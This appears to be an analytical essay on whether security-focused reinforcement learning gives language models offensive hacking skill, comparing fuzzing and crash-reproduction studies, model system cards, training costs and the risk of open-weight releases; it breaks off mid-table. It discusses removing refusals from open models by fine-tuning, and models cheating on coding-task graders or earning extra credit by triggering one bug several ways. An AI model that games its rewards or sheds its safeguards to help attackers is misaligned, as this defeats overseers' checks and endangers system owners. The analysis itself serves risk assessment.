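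The lower two rates are plausible. In Kim and colleagues' study, confirmed reports covered 33 flawed functions for every 1,000 that at least one model inspected in three Windows components that read disk images, and 3.2 per 1,000 in the other nine components. The true rates must be higher, because the models missed many flaws. They found only 58 of 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed over the following nine months.

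Suppose the model may report a flaw only if it submits an input that crashes the program. Suppose also that it can do this for 60% of the real flaws it flags, and that the oracle wrongly accepts an input for 0.2% of the false alarms. In the last row, the maintainer would then receive about 16 true reports and one false one, so 94% of the reports would be true. But 14 of the 30 flaws would go unreported, 3 because the model never flagged them and 11 because it couldn't trigger them.

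This is a strong practical reason to train models on executable proofs, but it applies only to flaws that an oracle can confirm. Even if crash training makes a model better at spotting logic bugs, a person may still have to pick its real finds out from many false alarms.

In Kim and colleagues' study, the seven models submitted 334 reports, of which 248 described distinct flaws, 28 were duplicates and 58 were invalid. Replaying the PoCs filtered out 56 of the invalid reports, which never produced a crash, often because the PoC wouldn't build or a file was missing.

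A real crash may not be a new vulnerability. *CyberGym* reports that GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, from which people confirmed 22 distinct, previously unknown flaws. Flaws also differ in severity. Kim and colleagues valued each find at Microsoft's maximum bounty for its type, which is $500 for a flaw that only crashes Windows and $8,000 for one that gives an ordinary user full control. A reward that treats all crashes alike does not favor the more serious flaws.

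### Rewarding every bug in a program

Naming the bug in a training task removes most of the search, while accepting any crash teaches the model to settle for the bug that is easiest to find. Brumley's "audit task", which credits each bug in a program once, is meant to avoid both problems. The model submits a PoC for every flaw it can prove, without being told how many there are.

The reward combines precision (the share of submissions that prove a real flaw) with recall (the share of the program's known flaws that the model found). If the model proves a flaw that the designers didn't know about, the grader adds it to the known set. Brumley indicates that the reward multiplies the two scores but gives no full formula, so the following example only multiplies them.

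Suppose a program has an easy bug and a hard one. Of eight attempts, seven submit only the easy bug and one submits both. If any crash earns 1 point, all eight attempts score 1, so every advantage under GRPO is 0 and the model learns nothing from finding the hard bug. In the audit task, the seven attempts score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the eighth scores 1 × 1 = 1. The mean is 0.5625, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +0.44 and the others get −0.06. An attempt that submitted the easy bug with three useless inputs would score only 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

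The reasoning is sound, but this is a vendor's account, and Brumley gives no results for a model before and after audit training.

The grader relies on stack traces to tell bugs apart, but one bug can produce several different traces. Kim and colleagues collected 48 reproductions of ten Windows bugs and found that sorting them by stack trace would have given a count of 20 bugs. A model in training could therefore earn extra credit by triggering one bug in several ways. Sheng and colleagues, whose benchmark also identifies crashes by the functions involved, limit this overcounting by counting at most three crashes per task.

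Kim and colleagues instead had GPT-6 Sol judge whether one minimal fix would stop both crashes, using each report's explanation and the replay records. GPT-6 Sol recognised all 48 reproductions as duplicates. They didn't test the opposite error, in which a judge merges different bugs that crash in similar ways. That error would deny a model in training credit for a real discovery.

The audit task also doesn't fully prepare a model for finding nothing. The prompt allows for programs with no bugs, but Brumley confirms at least one bug in every program before using it, so a model could still learn that a long enough search always finds one. Adding clean programs would require a rule for scoring empty submissions, for which precision is undefined. It would also require programs known to have no bugs, and nobody can be sure of that for real software.

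### R1-Fuzz

The clearest test of execution-rewarded training on real software is *R1-Fuzz* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model to help a fuzzer and compared it with the same model before training. It tested ten programs that read structured text, including the programming languages PHP and Lua and the databases SQLite and DuckDB. Ordinary fuzzers struggle with such programs because most random changes to a query or script make it invalid, so the program rejects it before reaching any interesting code.

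Lin and colleagues turned each program into thousands of small tasks. They ran an existing input and recorded each branch (a point where the program chooses between two paths) where the input took only one path. The model received that input and the code of the functions leading to the branch, and had to write a new input that took the other path. Comments and names in the code often help. In SQLite, for instance, a comment explains a special case that arises when a range starts and ends at the same distance, so a language model can write a query with such a range.

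The reward measured how close the new input came:

| Result of the new input | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the other path | 2 |
| Reaches the branch but takes the same path as before | 1 |
| Doesn't reach the function that contains the branch | Share of the original chain of function calls that it followed, from 0 to 1 |
| Is identical to the original input | 0.1 |

If the original input passed through four functions on its way to the branch and the new one followed the first three, the reward was 3/4 = 0.75. Because of this partial credit, a group of eight failed attempts could still provide a training signal. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on about 14,700 puzzles and kept 1,640 for testing.

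They then connected the model to AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, and ran the pair for 24 hours on each program. Whenever the fuzzer found an input that reached new code, the software around it generated puzzles about branches that no input had yet taken. The table also includes OpenAI's o4-mini, which did not have this training. The figures for live puzzles and code coverage are averages calculated from the published results for each program.

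| Model working with AFL++ | Test puzzles solved at first attempt | Live puzzles solved | Extra code reached, compared with AFL++ alone | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 9% | 2% | 21% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 51% | 9% | 36% | 23 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 13% | 41% | 15 |

Together, the models found 29 new bugs. By the time of the paper, developers had fixed or confirmed 24 of these and marked two as duplicates. The rise from 1 bug to 23 is the best available evidence that execution-rewarded training can help find unknown flaws. Training rewarded the model for reaching new code and never for causing a crash.

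The gain was 7 points on live puzzles, compared with 42 on test puzzles. Every test puzzle had a known solution, because some existing input had already taken the other path. The live puzzles were those the fuzzer had failed to solve, and some may have had no solution. The trained model beat o4-mini on the test puzzles but solved a smaller share of the live ones, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the test. The comparison is imperfect because each model faced different live puzzles, depending on what its fuzzer had already reached.

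Lin and colleagues also trained and fuzzed on the same ten programs. They gave the fuzzer the solutions to the training puzzles at the start, so the model couldn't earn credit by repeating them. But the model had already practised on those programs' code. The experiment shows that the skill carries over to unknown bugs in familiar programs. Training on five of the programs and fuzzing the other five would test whether it also carries over to unfamiliar ones.

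### Model, harness and human triage

Finding a new flaw usually takes a model, the software around it and people who check the result. R1-Fuzz compared a trained and an untrained model using the same software, so the effect of training can be roughly separated from the rest. The untrained model provided 21 of the 36 points of extra code coverage but found no more bugs than AFL++ alone, so almost all the additional bugs depended on the training.

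Two papers from 2026 credit security-trained models with finding new flaws or argue for using such models, but how much the training contributed is harder to tell. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes POVGEN, a system that combines fine-tuned open-weight models with program analysis. It found five previously unreported flaws in four C and C++ projects. Three are memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and these seldom help an attacker take control. The system did substantially worse when general-purpose models replaced the fine-tuned ones, so the training evidently contributed, but five flaws are too few to say how much.

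*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for models built specially for security, reports more than 100 new flaws in projects such as Kubernetes Dashboard. It credits them to its "white-box approach" as a whole, so the model's contribution is unclear. The figure counts flaws the team reported to the projects' owners, not flaws the owners confirmed, and the two counts can differ greatly when most alarms are false.

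Changing only the harness can greatly affect a model's results. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a crash on 18.1% of tasks with the Claude Code harness and 9.3% with OpenHands, which filled the model's limited context with whole files. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol reported 67% fewer flaws without its disassembler, a tool that turns compiled programs into readable code. The choice of model mattered more in their study, where five models using the same harness found between 4 and 116 flaws.

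When the model is weak, the surrounding software may account for most of a system's success at finding flaws. De Wachter (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects with a 4-billion-parameter model. Conventional program analysis chose the candidates and checked the results, while the model mainly ranked the candidates for examination. The model scored a flawed function above a harmless one 73% of the time, but above the function's repaired version only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a test on 75 known flaws, it ranked the flawed function in its project's top 25 in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as a random order would have.

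General-purpose models also find new flaws when given specialised harnesses. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports 39 in Windows, for which Microsoft paid $203,000 in bounties. In the paper's tests, ordinary coding agents came close to its own system at spotting flaws but struggled to prove them until they received the same debugging tools. Models also practise debugging and building inputs that reach a flaw during crash training, so better tools and better training may partly substitute for each other.

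Human checking is the easiest part of the work to overlook, because a paper may report only the flaws that passed it. Automation has reduced this work, at least for crashes. People corrected 10 of 334 verdicts in Kim and colleagues' comparison of models, and 54 of 892 in their experiments with different tools. Nearly all the corrections concerned how serious a flaw was or whether two reports described the same one.

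## Whether general coding training explains the skill

The small model in R1-Fuzz found almost no new bugs until Lin and colleagues trained it for the task, but large general-purpose models may not need such training. A rival hypothesis is that offensive skill comes mainly from general training in code, reasoning and long tasks, and that rewards for crashes and flags add only a little. If that is right, some of the apparent transfer from security training is really due to better programming. MiMo-V2.6, for example, improved at exploitation and at almost everything else at the same time.

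### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis that general coding training explains the skill is Anthropic's April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They said the capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

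Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Across about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, and Mythos Preview took full control of ten.

Anthropic's statement rules out training aimed at these particular abilities, but not all training on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, overstates this by reporting that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) described Claude's earlier security skills as "byproducts" of general development. It then explained that the company had assigned a small team to make Claude Sonnet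 4.5 better at finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation.

The April statement could still be true if Mythos Preview's training included similar tasks. The model might have practised finding and repairing flaws and become good at exploiting them without being taught to. That would be transfer from security training to another offensive skill, which is very different from learning all its security skills through ordinary programming.

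### The logic bugs Mythos Preview found

Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory-safety bugs because the team focused on finding that kind. They give four reasons for this focus, roughly in order of importance. Critical software such as operating systems and browsers is mostly written in C and C++. People have audited that software so often that the remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes them a good test. AddressSanitizer can confirm memory-safety bugs. The team also had long experience with memory corruption, so it could check the results quickly. The mix of published bugs therefore can't show that the model is better at finding memory bugs than logic bugs.

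In web applications, the model found logic bugs that let an attacker log in without the password or the two-factor code, and others that let an attacker delete data remotely. In widely used cryptography libraries, it found mistakes that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private traffic. It also found that the Linux kernel reveals one of its memory addresses to ordinary programs by design, which helps an attacker defeat address randomisation.

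Carlini and colleagues say the model can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does. For instance, it recognises that a login function is meant to keep unauthorised people out, even when the code contains a way round it. However, they give no count of the logic bugs and no false-alarm rate, and they withheld details of the web flaws because none had been patched. A login page also has much the same purpose everywhere, so a model can learn that purpose from textbooks, whereas the lending library's rule about who may waive a fine is specific to that library.

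### Shared skills and specific skills

The two hypotheses are easier to compare if we split the work into parts. Security work shares some skills with ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code, using a debugger, and forming a guess and testing it with an experiment. An attacker may also need more specific knowledge, such as how a program arranges its memory, what a network protocol permits, or what an application's owners intended.

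| Skill | Practice in ordinary coding tasks | Practice in crash-reproduction tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading unfamiliar code | A lot | A lot |
| Debugging and running experiments | A lot | A lot |
| Controlling memory layout | Little | Some, but the sanitizer stops the program at the first error |
| Rules of protocols and file formats | Some | A lot for file formats, less for protocols |
| Working out what an application intends | A lot | Little |

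The last row matters for logic bugs because a programmer who adds a feature to the library's website has to work out who should be able to use it, and the project's tests may fail if the answer is wrong. Crash tasks don't involve that decision. Coding practice could therefore prepare a model for missing permission checks better than practice on buffer overflows does, even though only the overflow practice counts as security training.

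If a lack of shared skills limits a model, coding practice should raise its scores on memory bugs, logic bugs and networks alike, and crash practice should help little more than the same amount of coding practice. If a lack of specific skills is the limit, crash practice should help most with memory errors and file formats, less with exploits, and hardly at all with an application's own rules. Two models that are equally good at programming could then differ greatly as attackers.

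I think general coding training more likely explains part of the skill than all or none of it, because finding a flaw mostly takes skills shared with ordinary coding, while finishing an exploit depends more on skills specific to exploitation.

### A model kept away from security tasks

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, comes closer to testing this. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This is a stronger statement than the one about Mythos Preview because it concerns the tasks themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, then the company's best model for security work.

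| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz programs: caused at least a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz programs: took full control (of about 830 entry points) | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress towards an exploit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
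| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets a patched program and a place to feed it input, but no information about any flaw. In the Firefox test, the model gets known crashes and has to produce an exploit. CyScenarioBench, which Irregular built, adds simulated employees and defences that respond to the attack, though Anthropic used only nine of its challenges.

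The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the best published evidence that general coding training explains the skill. Neither model had deliberate security training, yet the share of programs the model crashed doubled, Firefox exploits rose sixfold, and complete exploits on ExploitBench went from 2 to 99. Two months earlier, Mythos Preview had been the only model to get out of V8's sandbox reliably. Models can evidently acquire that skill without practicing on crashes.

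Opus 5 also did well on networks. An early version tested by AISI completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. On Doing Life, a similar range with antivirus software and other basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model AISI had tested by then. These results fit the earlier finding that gpt-oss failed on ranges largely because it lacked general skill as an agent.

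But Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at finishing exploits, even though the system card rates it as comparable to Mythos 5, or ahead of it, on many general tests. The Firefox results are the clearest. Both models make partial progress in about nine attempts out of ten, and Mythos 5 nearly always goes on to finish, while Opus 5 finishes about 60% of the time. Anthropic reads the similar partial scores as near-equal skill at finding flaws. That can't be right for this test, because it hands the model the crashes, and partial progress means gaining control of a processor register. The two models are about equal in the early part of an exploit and differ in the later part. (On the OSS-Fuzz programs, a split as uneven as 4 to 13 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so that gap is weaker evidence.)

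Anthropic places Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview on security tests, and says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview's abilities in this area. If that is right, most of Mythos 5's lead came from something other than security training, perhaps a larger model or different pretraining. General ability at a smaller scale doesn't seem to be enough, since Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic also describes as not optimised for security, produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench.

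Opus 5 is an imperfect test case too. Its training data included public text from the internet, which presumably contains many security write-ups, and its knowledge runs to May 2026, by which time Mozilla had patched the Firefox flaws. It also trained on synthetic data from other models, which the system card doesn't name. If one of them was a strong attacker, Opus 5 could have picked up some of that model's working habits, even from data on other subjects.

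The previous spring, Anthropic tried to limit Opus 4.7's security skills separately from its general ones during training. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the model as ahead of Opus 4.6 overall but about level with it on security. So general progress doesn't always improve offensive skill, at least over one release. It would help to know how Anthropic did this. If it removed security material from the training data, the result would suggest that the material had mattered, but if it taught the model to hold back, the result would be little evidence of where the skill comes from.

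### What happens when developers do train on security

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) announced "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" in a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for coding. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it says it "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The earlier gains came without that kind of training, so they favour the hypothesis that general coding training explains the skill.

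OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives scores for all three models.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 37.9% | 38.2% | 64.7% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |

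The CTF score rose by ten points while the software engineering score stayed flat, but security training may not be the cause. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.7 on CTFs, compared with 1.9 on command-line work and 3.0 on desktop tasks. CTF players spend most of their time at a command line, so better command-line skills could account for the whole gain. Comparing GPT-5.2-Codex with GPT-5.2 doesn't show whether general coding training explains the CTF gain, because Codex's extra coding training barely changed its coding scores.

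GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved defenders, is a closer match to the model it came from. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) compares the two.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing a crash) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in complex software and proving them) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| ExploitGym (complete exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 | 1.9 |

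The gain is largest for exploitation, where specific skills should matter most. This evidence suggests that specialisation adds little for crashes and a fair amount for exploits, much like the pattern in Anthropic's models.

GPT-5.5-Cyber is also more permissive than GPT-5.5, which could explain the gap in scores without any difference in skill. Models are more likely to refuse a request for a working exploit than a request to reproduce a crash. If GPT-5.5 had refused 34% of the ExploitGym tasks and the two models were equally good at the rest, the gap would be the same (39.5 × 0.66 ≈ 26). OpenAI doesn't describe the training or give a refusal rate. Testing the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber could separate the two effects, because OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable. The difference between the preview's score and the full version's would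 come mostly from skill.

Security training can add much more to models that start out weaker. *CyberFactory (2026)* turns public records of real vulnerabilities into tasks that a program can check, then fine-tunes a Qwen 3.5 model on successful attempts. The resulting model, OpenAegis, scored 28.5 points higher than its base model. It also beat the general-purpose GLM 5.2 by 14.8 points and Kimi K2.7 by 6.4 in the same agent harness.

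The 28.5-point gain is too large for security training to be only a thin layer on top of general coding skill. But OpenAegis learned from a teacher that followed written guidance on security analysis, and it came to work the same way without that guidance. Much of its gain may be in method, which a model could perhaps learn from debugging ordinary software.

### The experiment that would decide

A developer could separate the hypotheses by training three copies of one checkpoint. The first would train only on coding tasks, the second only on security tasks, and the third on an equal mix of both. Compute and all other training conditions would be the same for each copy. The developer would then test all three copies, and the original checkpoint, on coding, crash reproduction, exploits and logic bugs.

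The mixture is needed because the effects of coding skill and security skill probably multiply. Suppose an attack takes 20 ordinary steps and two specialised ones, and the model has to get them all right. Suppose also that coding practice improves only the ordinary steps, security practice improves only the specialised ones, and half the practice brings three-quarters of the benefit.

| Training | Success per ordinary step | Success per specialised step | Success on the whole attack |
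|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Coding only | 95% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Security only | 90% | 80% | 7.8% |
| Half of each | 93.75% | 72.5% | 14.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it may be pointless to ask what share of the skill comes from general training. Either kind of practice roughly triples the success rate, and the mixture beats both. A developer who ran only the coding copy or only the security copy would attribute the skill to whichever training that copy received. In real training, security practice also exercises the ordinary steps, so the security copy has to take the coding tests too.

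The hypotheses predict different results:

| Test | If shared skills are the obstacle | If specific skills are the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New coding tasks | The security copy improves nearly as much as the coding copy | Mainly the coding copy improves |
| Crash reproduction | The coding copy nearly matches the security copy | The security copy is well ahead |
| Complete exploits | Both copies improve by similar amounts | Neither improves much unless the security tasks include exploits |
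| Logic bugs | Both copies improve by similar amounts | Crash practice helps little, and coding practice helps only if it teaches intent |

For a fair comparison, the coding and security tasks need similar starting success rates, or GRPO will get more training signal from one set than from the other. The coding set must not contain security fixes, which are common in real projects' histories. For a clean test of transfer to logic bugs, the security set should contain only bugs that cause crashes.

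The starting checkpoint also affects the comparison. A checkpoint that has already had months of coding training has less to gain from more of it, which would make the security copy look better than it should. Running the experiment from an early checkpoint and a late one would show whether the answer changes as models improve. Because AnonVul has only 132 logic bugs, small differences would also be hard to detect without several training runs and repeated tests.

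No study published in 2026 appears to have trained all three copies. *MiST (2026)* used a similar design at a different stage of training. It gave two models identical fine-tuning, but first put one of them through mid-training on security documents. That model did better on nearly all the security tests, by 8.8 points on one, but scored 1.5 points lower on another. The fine-tuning can't explain the gain, since both models had it. But the tests mostly measure knowledge of security, and without a model given the same amount of mid-training on coding documents, we can't tell how much of the gain would have come from any extra training.

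The Opus and Mythos models are a better guide to bug-finding, but they differ from one another in too many ways for a controlled comparison. A university group could run a small version of the experiment with the 9-billion-parameter model and crash tasks that Xiaomi published. The result might not hold for the largest models, which provide the best evidence for the general hypothesis.

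## What transfer means for the spread of offensive capability

The model and tasks that a university could use for this experiment are just as available to anyone who wants to break into computers. The argument that such releases spread offensive capability has five premises:

1. The recipe for the training is public.
2. Other people can afford to repeat it.
3. The gains reach skills that attackers need.
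4. The gains go beyond what attackers can already get elsewhere.
5. Defenders don't gain as much as attackers.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each were independently 80% likely to be true, the conclusion would be only about 33% likely (0.8⁵). But the premises aren't independent, because broad transfer would make the gains both more useful to attackers and harder to get elsewhere.

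### What Xiaomi published

TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's September release included resources for reinforcement learning as well as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, MiMo-V2.6-Flash and the 9-billion-parameter model. The table compares what the company released with what it seems to have kept private.

| Released | Apparently not released |
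|---|---|
| Pro and Flash after reinforcement learning | Pro and Flash before reinforcement learning |
| The 9-billion-parameter model, trained on recordings of MiMo | The recordings (77.4 billion tokens, 14% of them on security) |
| About 7,000 training tasks, including about 1,000 on crash reproduction, with their automatic checks | The other tasks that Pro and Flash trained on |
| Training software, simple agent harnesses and a log of the run | – |

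Training the small model to copy MiMo's recordings raised its score on the in-house crash test from 5.7% to 31.3%, and practice on the 1,000 tasks then raised it to 47.0%. The copying stage produced about 62% of the total gain. Anyone can download the model from that stage and use the tasks and software to try to reproduce the rest of the gain.

The recipe is public only for crash reproduction, the one security skill for which *MiMo-V2.6* reports the small model's scores. Nobody has shown that following the recipe produces a capable attacker.

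Much of the recipe was also public before Xiaomi released anything. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, other researchers had already packaged more than a thousand of them for CyberGym, and GRPO dates from 2024. Xiaomi's main contribution was to save others the work of choosing a reliable check and getting the software to run at scale. The choice of check matters because an unreliable one can ruin the training.

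### What it costs to repeat

TechNode puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash. Each model made about 750,000 attempts in under six days, so each attempt cost roughly $3.50 for Pro and $1.10 for Flash.

Those sums paid for practice in every subject. Security made up 4% of the tasks, so a proportional share would be about $105,000 for Pro and $34,000 for Flash. The true share could be several times higher or lower, because attempts in some of Xiaomi's data sources were up to 90 times as long as in others. *MiMo-V2.6* doesn't give the cost of training the 9-billion-parameter model, which was probably much lower.

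The figures leave out the cost of building the original models, which anyone who starts from published weights can avoid. They also leave out staff costs. Faulty GPU memory, network failures and overloaded machines interrupted both large runs, and Xiaomi's team repeatedly had to close loopholes that let models cheat on coding tasks. The published software makes such problems easier to handle, but a newcomer would still need people who understand large training runs.

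Governments, companies and perhaps the richest criminal groups could afford these costs. Even the run for Pro fits the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their hypothetical attacker, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

Most attackers have no reason to repeat the training run, because they can download Pro already trained. The training method matters more to someone who wants to extend it, for example by replacing crash reproduction with complete exploits or by applying it to a better model. Xiaomi's costs are only a rough guide for that person, since the new tasks would need their own reliable checks.

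### Whether attackers need these skills

The experiments in earlier sections leave this premise in doubt. They show large gains on the trained task, but they provide little evidence about how much training a model to find crashes would, alone, improve its ability to exploit bugs or attack networks. It is also unclear whether ordinary criminals need these skills.

Sanabria (2026), who writes a newsletter for security defenders, argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most criminals have little reason to look for new flaws, because they can still break into plenty of systems through flaws that are years old. Sanabria observes that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges, because criminals want easy money. Criminals already use AI to polish phishing messages, clone websites and carry out some steps of an attack, but as of September 2026, Sanabria had seen no rise in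 attacks that used previously unknown flaws.

If Sanabria is right, better bug-finding matters mainly for spies and other attackers with well-defended targets. Crash reproduction could still help attackers exploit known flaws. An attacker who reads the public notice of a newly patched flaw has much the same starting point as a model in Xiaomi's crash tasks, and could use a triggering input against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. But the flaw would have to be a memory error, and the attacker would still need to turn the crash into an exploit. For the old flaws that Sanabria describes, working exploits often exist already.

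Privilege escalation is closer to what ordinary attackers do, and PrivEsc-LLM is small enough to run cheaply on local hardware. But it learned privilege escalation by practicing it directly, so its success is better evidence about how easily someone could train a model for a particular attack than about transfer.

Demand could also change quickly, since Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI as soon as it can carry out whole attacks. A month after Sanabria's post, a wave of critical flaws was disclosed, including some in the code-hosting service GitLab. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this "Black October" as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Defenders often find the flaws that are disclosed, however, so the wave doesn't show that attacks increased. It is evidence that people are finding more flaws, but not that open training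 recipes are responsible.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Absolute risk is the total harm people could do with the technology, regardless of who released each part. A model can be dangerous in absolute terms but add almost no marginal risk if an equally good one is already available.

Xiaomi's small model adds little for an attacker who can download Pro. The small model scores 47.0% on a short version of the in-house test, while Pro scores 80.2% on the full version. The risk from the recipe is harder to assess because people can apply it to any open model, including later and better ones. Its marginal risk is the difference between what those models can do with the recipe and what they could do without it. For crash reproduction, that difference may be small by now. GLM-5.3 already triggers the intended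 flaw in 78.8% of CyberGym tasks, so it has at most about 21 points left to gain. Models have much more room to improve at exploits, but nobody has measured how much training on crashes would help.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about a model once its weights are released. They compared gpt-oss with other open models and with o3, and judged the marginal risk small. They had given further training only to gpt-oss, which gave it an advantage, so the comparison if anything overstated the marginal risk.

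They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose a government objects only to releases that improve an amateur attacker's chance of success by more than five percentage points over the best existing tool. Ten successive releases that each add four points would all be acceptable, but together they would add 40 points.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models is the usual measure of what an open release could add. AISI, Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that gap in 2026.

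AISI finds the closed model that an open one matches and counts the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on cyber ranges, which gives a gap of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, applies the same idea to an index of cyber capability.

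| Estimate | Open model | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (2026), May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects combined | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months for earlier open models, so the gap seems to have narrowed. CAISI does not estimate how many months GLM-5.2 lags in cyber, but judges it probably the best open model at its release, though still significantly less capable than the best closed US models. In September, MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved about as many ExploitGym tasks as Claude Mythos Preview had in the spring, a lag of roughly five months, although the test settings may have differed.

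A gap of only months can mean a large difference in skill. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched neither. If the gap stays between four and seven months, counting from AISI's report of December 1, open models would solve Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, between about April and July 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from few data points, and open models have tended to do relatively worse on ranges.

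Some private tests show a smaller gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. These results may differ from CAISI's because the tasks were different. Open and closed models could be close at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them, as Pro and the closed models are in Xiaomi's own results.

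An open model can also increase what attackers can do even if it trails the best closed models, because closed models increasingly refuse to help with attacks. OpenAI's default filters, for example, blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5 in Wang and colleagues' tests of ExploitGym. Users can train an open model to stop refusing, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss without damaging its abilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* summarises AISI's concerns that open models are much cheaper to run, that nobody controls who uses them, and that defenders get less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

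Better safeguards on closed models increase the marginal risk of an open release. An open model that is five months behind adds little to what attackers can already do if they can easily trick the best closed models into helping, but it may be the best tool that many attackers can get if the safeguards work.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Attackers and defenders both benefit from finding a flaw first, so the same model can help either. R1-Fuzz led developers to fix bugs in widely used programs, and CyberForge's execution-checked data made models better at repairing flaws.

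People who publish models argue that openness favours defence. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during what the article calls OpenAI's breach. Cisco published its Antares models so others could use them to look for flaws in code. Defenders can also run an open model on their own machines, without sending confidential code to a commercial provider or having its filters misclassify their work as an attack.

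Xiaomi favors publishing because it wants others to be able to reproduce and compare reinforcement learning experiments generally. Publishing also benefits security research, because outsiders would find it hard to answer questions about transfer in this field without a published model and its training tasks.

The Next Web also quotes a critic of such releases, Papadatos, who calls Delangue's claim overstated. Papadatos says a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its systems.

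A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose a program has ten exploitable flaws. A defender searches it and publishes fixes for whatever the search finds, and then an attacker searches with an equally good tool. If each search finds any given flaw with probability p, and a machine has installed the fix for any flaw the defender found with probability s, then

usable flaws = 10 × p × (1 − s × p)

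This is the average number of flaws that the attacker knows about and can still use on a given machine.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if every machine gets the fixes | Usable flaws if half do |
|---|---|---|
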